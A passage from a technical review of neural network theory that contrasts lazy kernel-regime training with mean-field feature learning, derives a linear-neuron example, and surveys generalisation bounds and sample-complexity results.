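However, the networks' initial outputs were random, of order one under the first scaling and of order $1/\sqrt m$ under the second, so part of the difference may come from the initial output rather than from fixed features. In a second experiment, Chizat and colleagues gave networks of width 50 zero initial output and fresh examples at every step, so neither the initial output nor a shortage of data could cause errors. The networks still learned the target well from small initial weights and poorly from large ones, which make training lazy. This fits the width limits of Ghorbani and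 colleagues, since 50 neurons in 100 dimensions are far too few for a linearised network to represent the teacher.

With the factor $1/m$, the output is an average over neurons. As $m$ grows, the average becomes an integral,

$$f(x)=\int a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\,d\rho(a,w),$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of the neurons' weights. This is the mean-field limit. Each neuron moves down the gradient of the loss and feels the other neurons only through the output $f$, so training becomes a deterministic flow of the distribution $\rho$. (Because each neuron's gradient contains a factor $1/m$, the step size has to grow in proportion to $m$.) The tangent kernel is an average over $\rho$ as well. It has no randomness left at infinite width, but it changes as $\rho$ changes.

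A network with linear neurons shows exactly how the output factor matters. Let the target be $u\cdot x$, the output factor $m^{-c}$ and the data unlimited, and start from standard Gaussian weights with zero initial output. Write $b_r=w_r\cdot u$ for the component of neuron $r$ along the hidden direction and $s=m^{-c}\sum_ra_rb_r$ for the fraction of the target learned so far. For $m$ much larger than $d$, gradient flow gives

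$$\frac{da_r}{dt}=m^{-c}(1-s)\,b_r,\qquad \frac{db_r}{dt}=m^{-c}(1-s)\,a_r.$$

So $a_r+b_r$ grows by some factor $e^\tau$ that is the same for all neurons, and $a_r-b_r$ shrinks by the same factor. Summing over the neurons gives $s=m^{1-c}\sinh2\tau$. Training ends at $s=1$, when the mean square of $b_r$ has risen from 1 to

$$\cosh2\tau=\sqrt{1+m^{2c-2}}.$$

| Output factor | Mean square along $u$ after training, $m=100$ | $m=10{,}000$ | Infinite width |
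|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt m$ | 1.005 | 1.00005 | 1 |
| $m^{-3/4}$ | 1.05 | 1.005 | 1 |
| $1/m$ | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

All three networks learn the target perfectly, but when the network is very wide, only the factor $1/m$ makes the hidden weights reflect the direction that mattered. The effect is much stronger if the initial weights are a tenth as large. The mean square of the hidden weights along $u$ then rises from 0.01 to 1, a hundred times its value in any other direction. With an output factor smaller than $1/m$, the weights would have to grow without limit as the network widened.

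Yang and Hu (2021) extended this classification to networks of any fixed depth, letting each layer's output factor, initial variance and step size be powers of the width. They found that whenever training is stable and changes the function, the infinite-width limit either follows a fixed kernel or learns features, but never both. In a deep network, a feature-learning limit can keep the factor $1/\sqrt m$ in the hidden layers and divide only the final sum by $m$, provided the step sizes grow to match. The features in the kernel regime are therefore fixed because of the NTK scaling, not because of infinite width. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) cites Yang and Hu for the conclusion that networks in this regime cannot adapt to low-dimensional structure.

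### Guarantees for networks that learn features

Test-error bounds for feature-learning limits exist, but they assume more about the data or the outcome of training than the kernel bounds do. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-Field Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, bound the error of a mean-field network through the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ between its final and initial distributions of weights. Suppose that $D\le\tfrac12$, the activation function is smooth and never exceeds 1 in size, and the output weights start with variance 1. For losses between 0 and 1 that change no faster than the prediction, the test loss exceeds the training loss, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by at most

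$$4\sqrt{\frac Dn}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $D=\tfrac12$ and 10,000 examples, this is 0.08 at 99% confidence. Unlike most of the bounds in earlier sections, it is informative at a realistic sample size, and it does not involve the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$.

But the limit on $D$ is restrictive in high dimensions. For inputs of length one, $u\cdot x$ is only about $1/\sqrt d$, so neurons with unit-variance weights must grow by a factor of about $\sqrt d$ along $u$ to respond strongly to it. At $d=100$, that change alone gives a divergence of about 47. The theorem therefore does not reproduce the small sample sizes for hidden directions. A corollary for classification assumes that some mean-field network produces the labels exactly and that training reaches the global minimum of the penalised loss.

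More recent theorems give explicit sample sizes for finite networks on Gaussian data. Chen and colleagues applied their 2025 bound, which is based on the training trajectory, to a noisy target with one hidden direction, training the hidden layer before the output layer. Their method needs about $d^{s/2+2}$ examples, where $s$ is the information exponent, and the main term $\Gamma$ of their bound then goes to zero. For the cubic Hermite target, this is $d^{3.5}$, more than the kernel's $d^3$. The bound improves on the kernel only if the target's degree is greater than $s/2+2$, as with a quartic target that has a quadratic part, where the method needs about $d^3$ examples and the kernel needs $d^4$.

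The sharpest results are much closer to the theoretical minimum. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) gives a gradient-based method for two-layer networks that finds any single hidden direction from about $d^{s_*/2}$ examples, or $d$ if that is larger, where $s_*$ is the generative exponent. This number of examples matches, up to logarithmic factors, a lower bound for a broad class of efficient algorithms. For several hidden directions, Zhang and colleagues bound the test error of networks whose width grows more slowly than any power of $d$, whereas the kernel transfer theorems need widths that grow as powers of $n$.

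These theorems assume Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on a few hidden directions of the input, and often require training one layer at a time, so they do not cover ordinary training on ordinary data. Zhang and colleagues also train the two layers on separate data, reset the biases in between, and stop training the hidden layer at a chosen step. The kernel transfer theorems allow much more general inputs and simultaneous training of all the hidden layers, but they assume the target is smooth with respect to the kernel.

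### Where the kernel does as well

Much of the kernel's disadvantage comes from targets whose structure it cannot use. A general polynomial of degree $k$ in $d$ variables has about $d^k/k!$ free coefficients, so every method needs on the order of $d^k$ examples to learn it. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that kernel ridge regression learns a target's entire component of degree at most $\ell$ once the number of examples $n$ is well above $d^\ell\log d$. For a quadratic function that depends on all $d$ directions in an unstructured way, feature learning can therefore improve the constant in the required sample size but not the power of $d$.

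The relevant directions can also be identified from the inputs, without labels. The lower bounds assume that inputs vary equally in all directions. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that if inputs lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace, the dimension of that subspace may determine how well random features work. The gap for real images could therefore be much smaller than the one calculated from the number of pixels.

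Learning features may not help when there are few examples. Below about $d$ examples, no method can reliably identify a general hidden direction in Gaussian data, so adapting its features gives a network no advantage over a kernel. Consistent with this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that networks and their linearised versions performed similarly when trained on few CIFAR-10 images.

Lazy training also has stronger convergence guarantees. Under the conditions given earlier, the training error falls exponentially for any labels, whereas most mean-field results establish convergence without a rate. Wei and colleagues note that earlier rates could be exponentially slow in the dimension. Feature learning can be slow in practice too. In the width-50 experiment, for a range of initial weight sizes between the lazy and feature-learning regimes, the loss was still falling when training stopped.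 Mohamadi and colleagues found that the small initial weights that removed the delay in generalising also slowed training.
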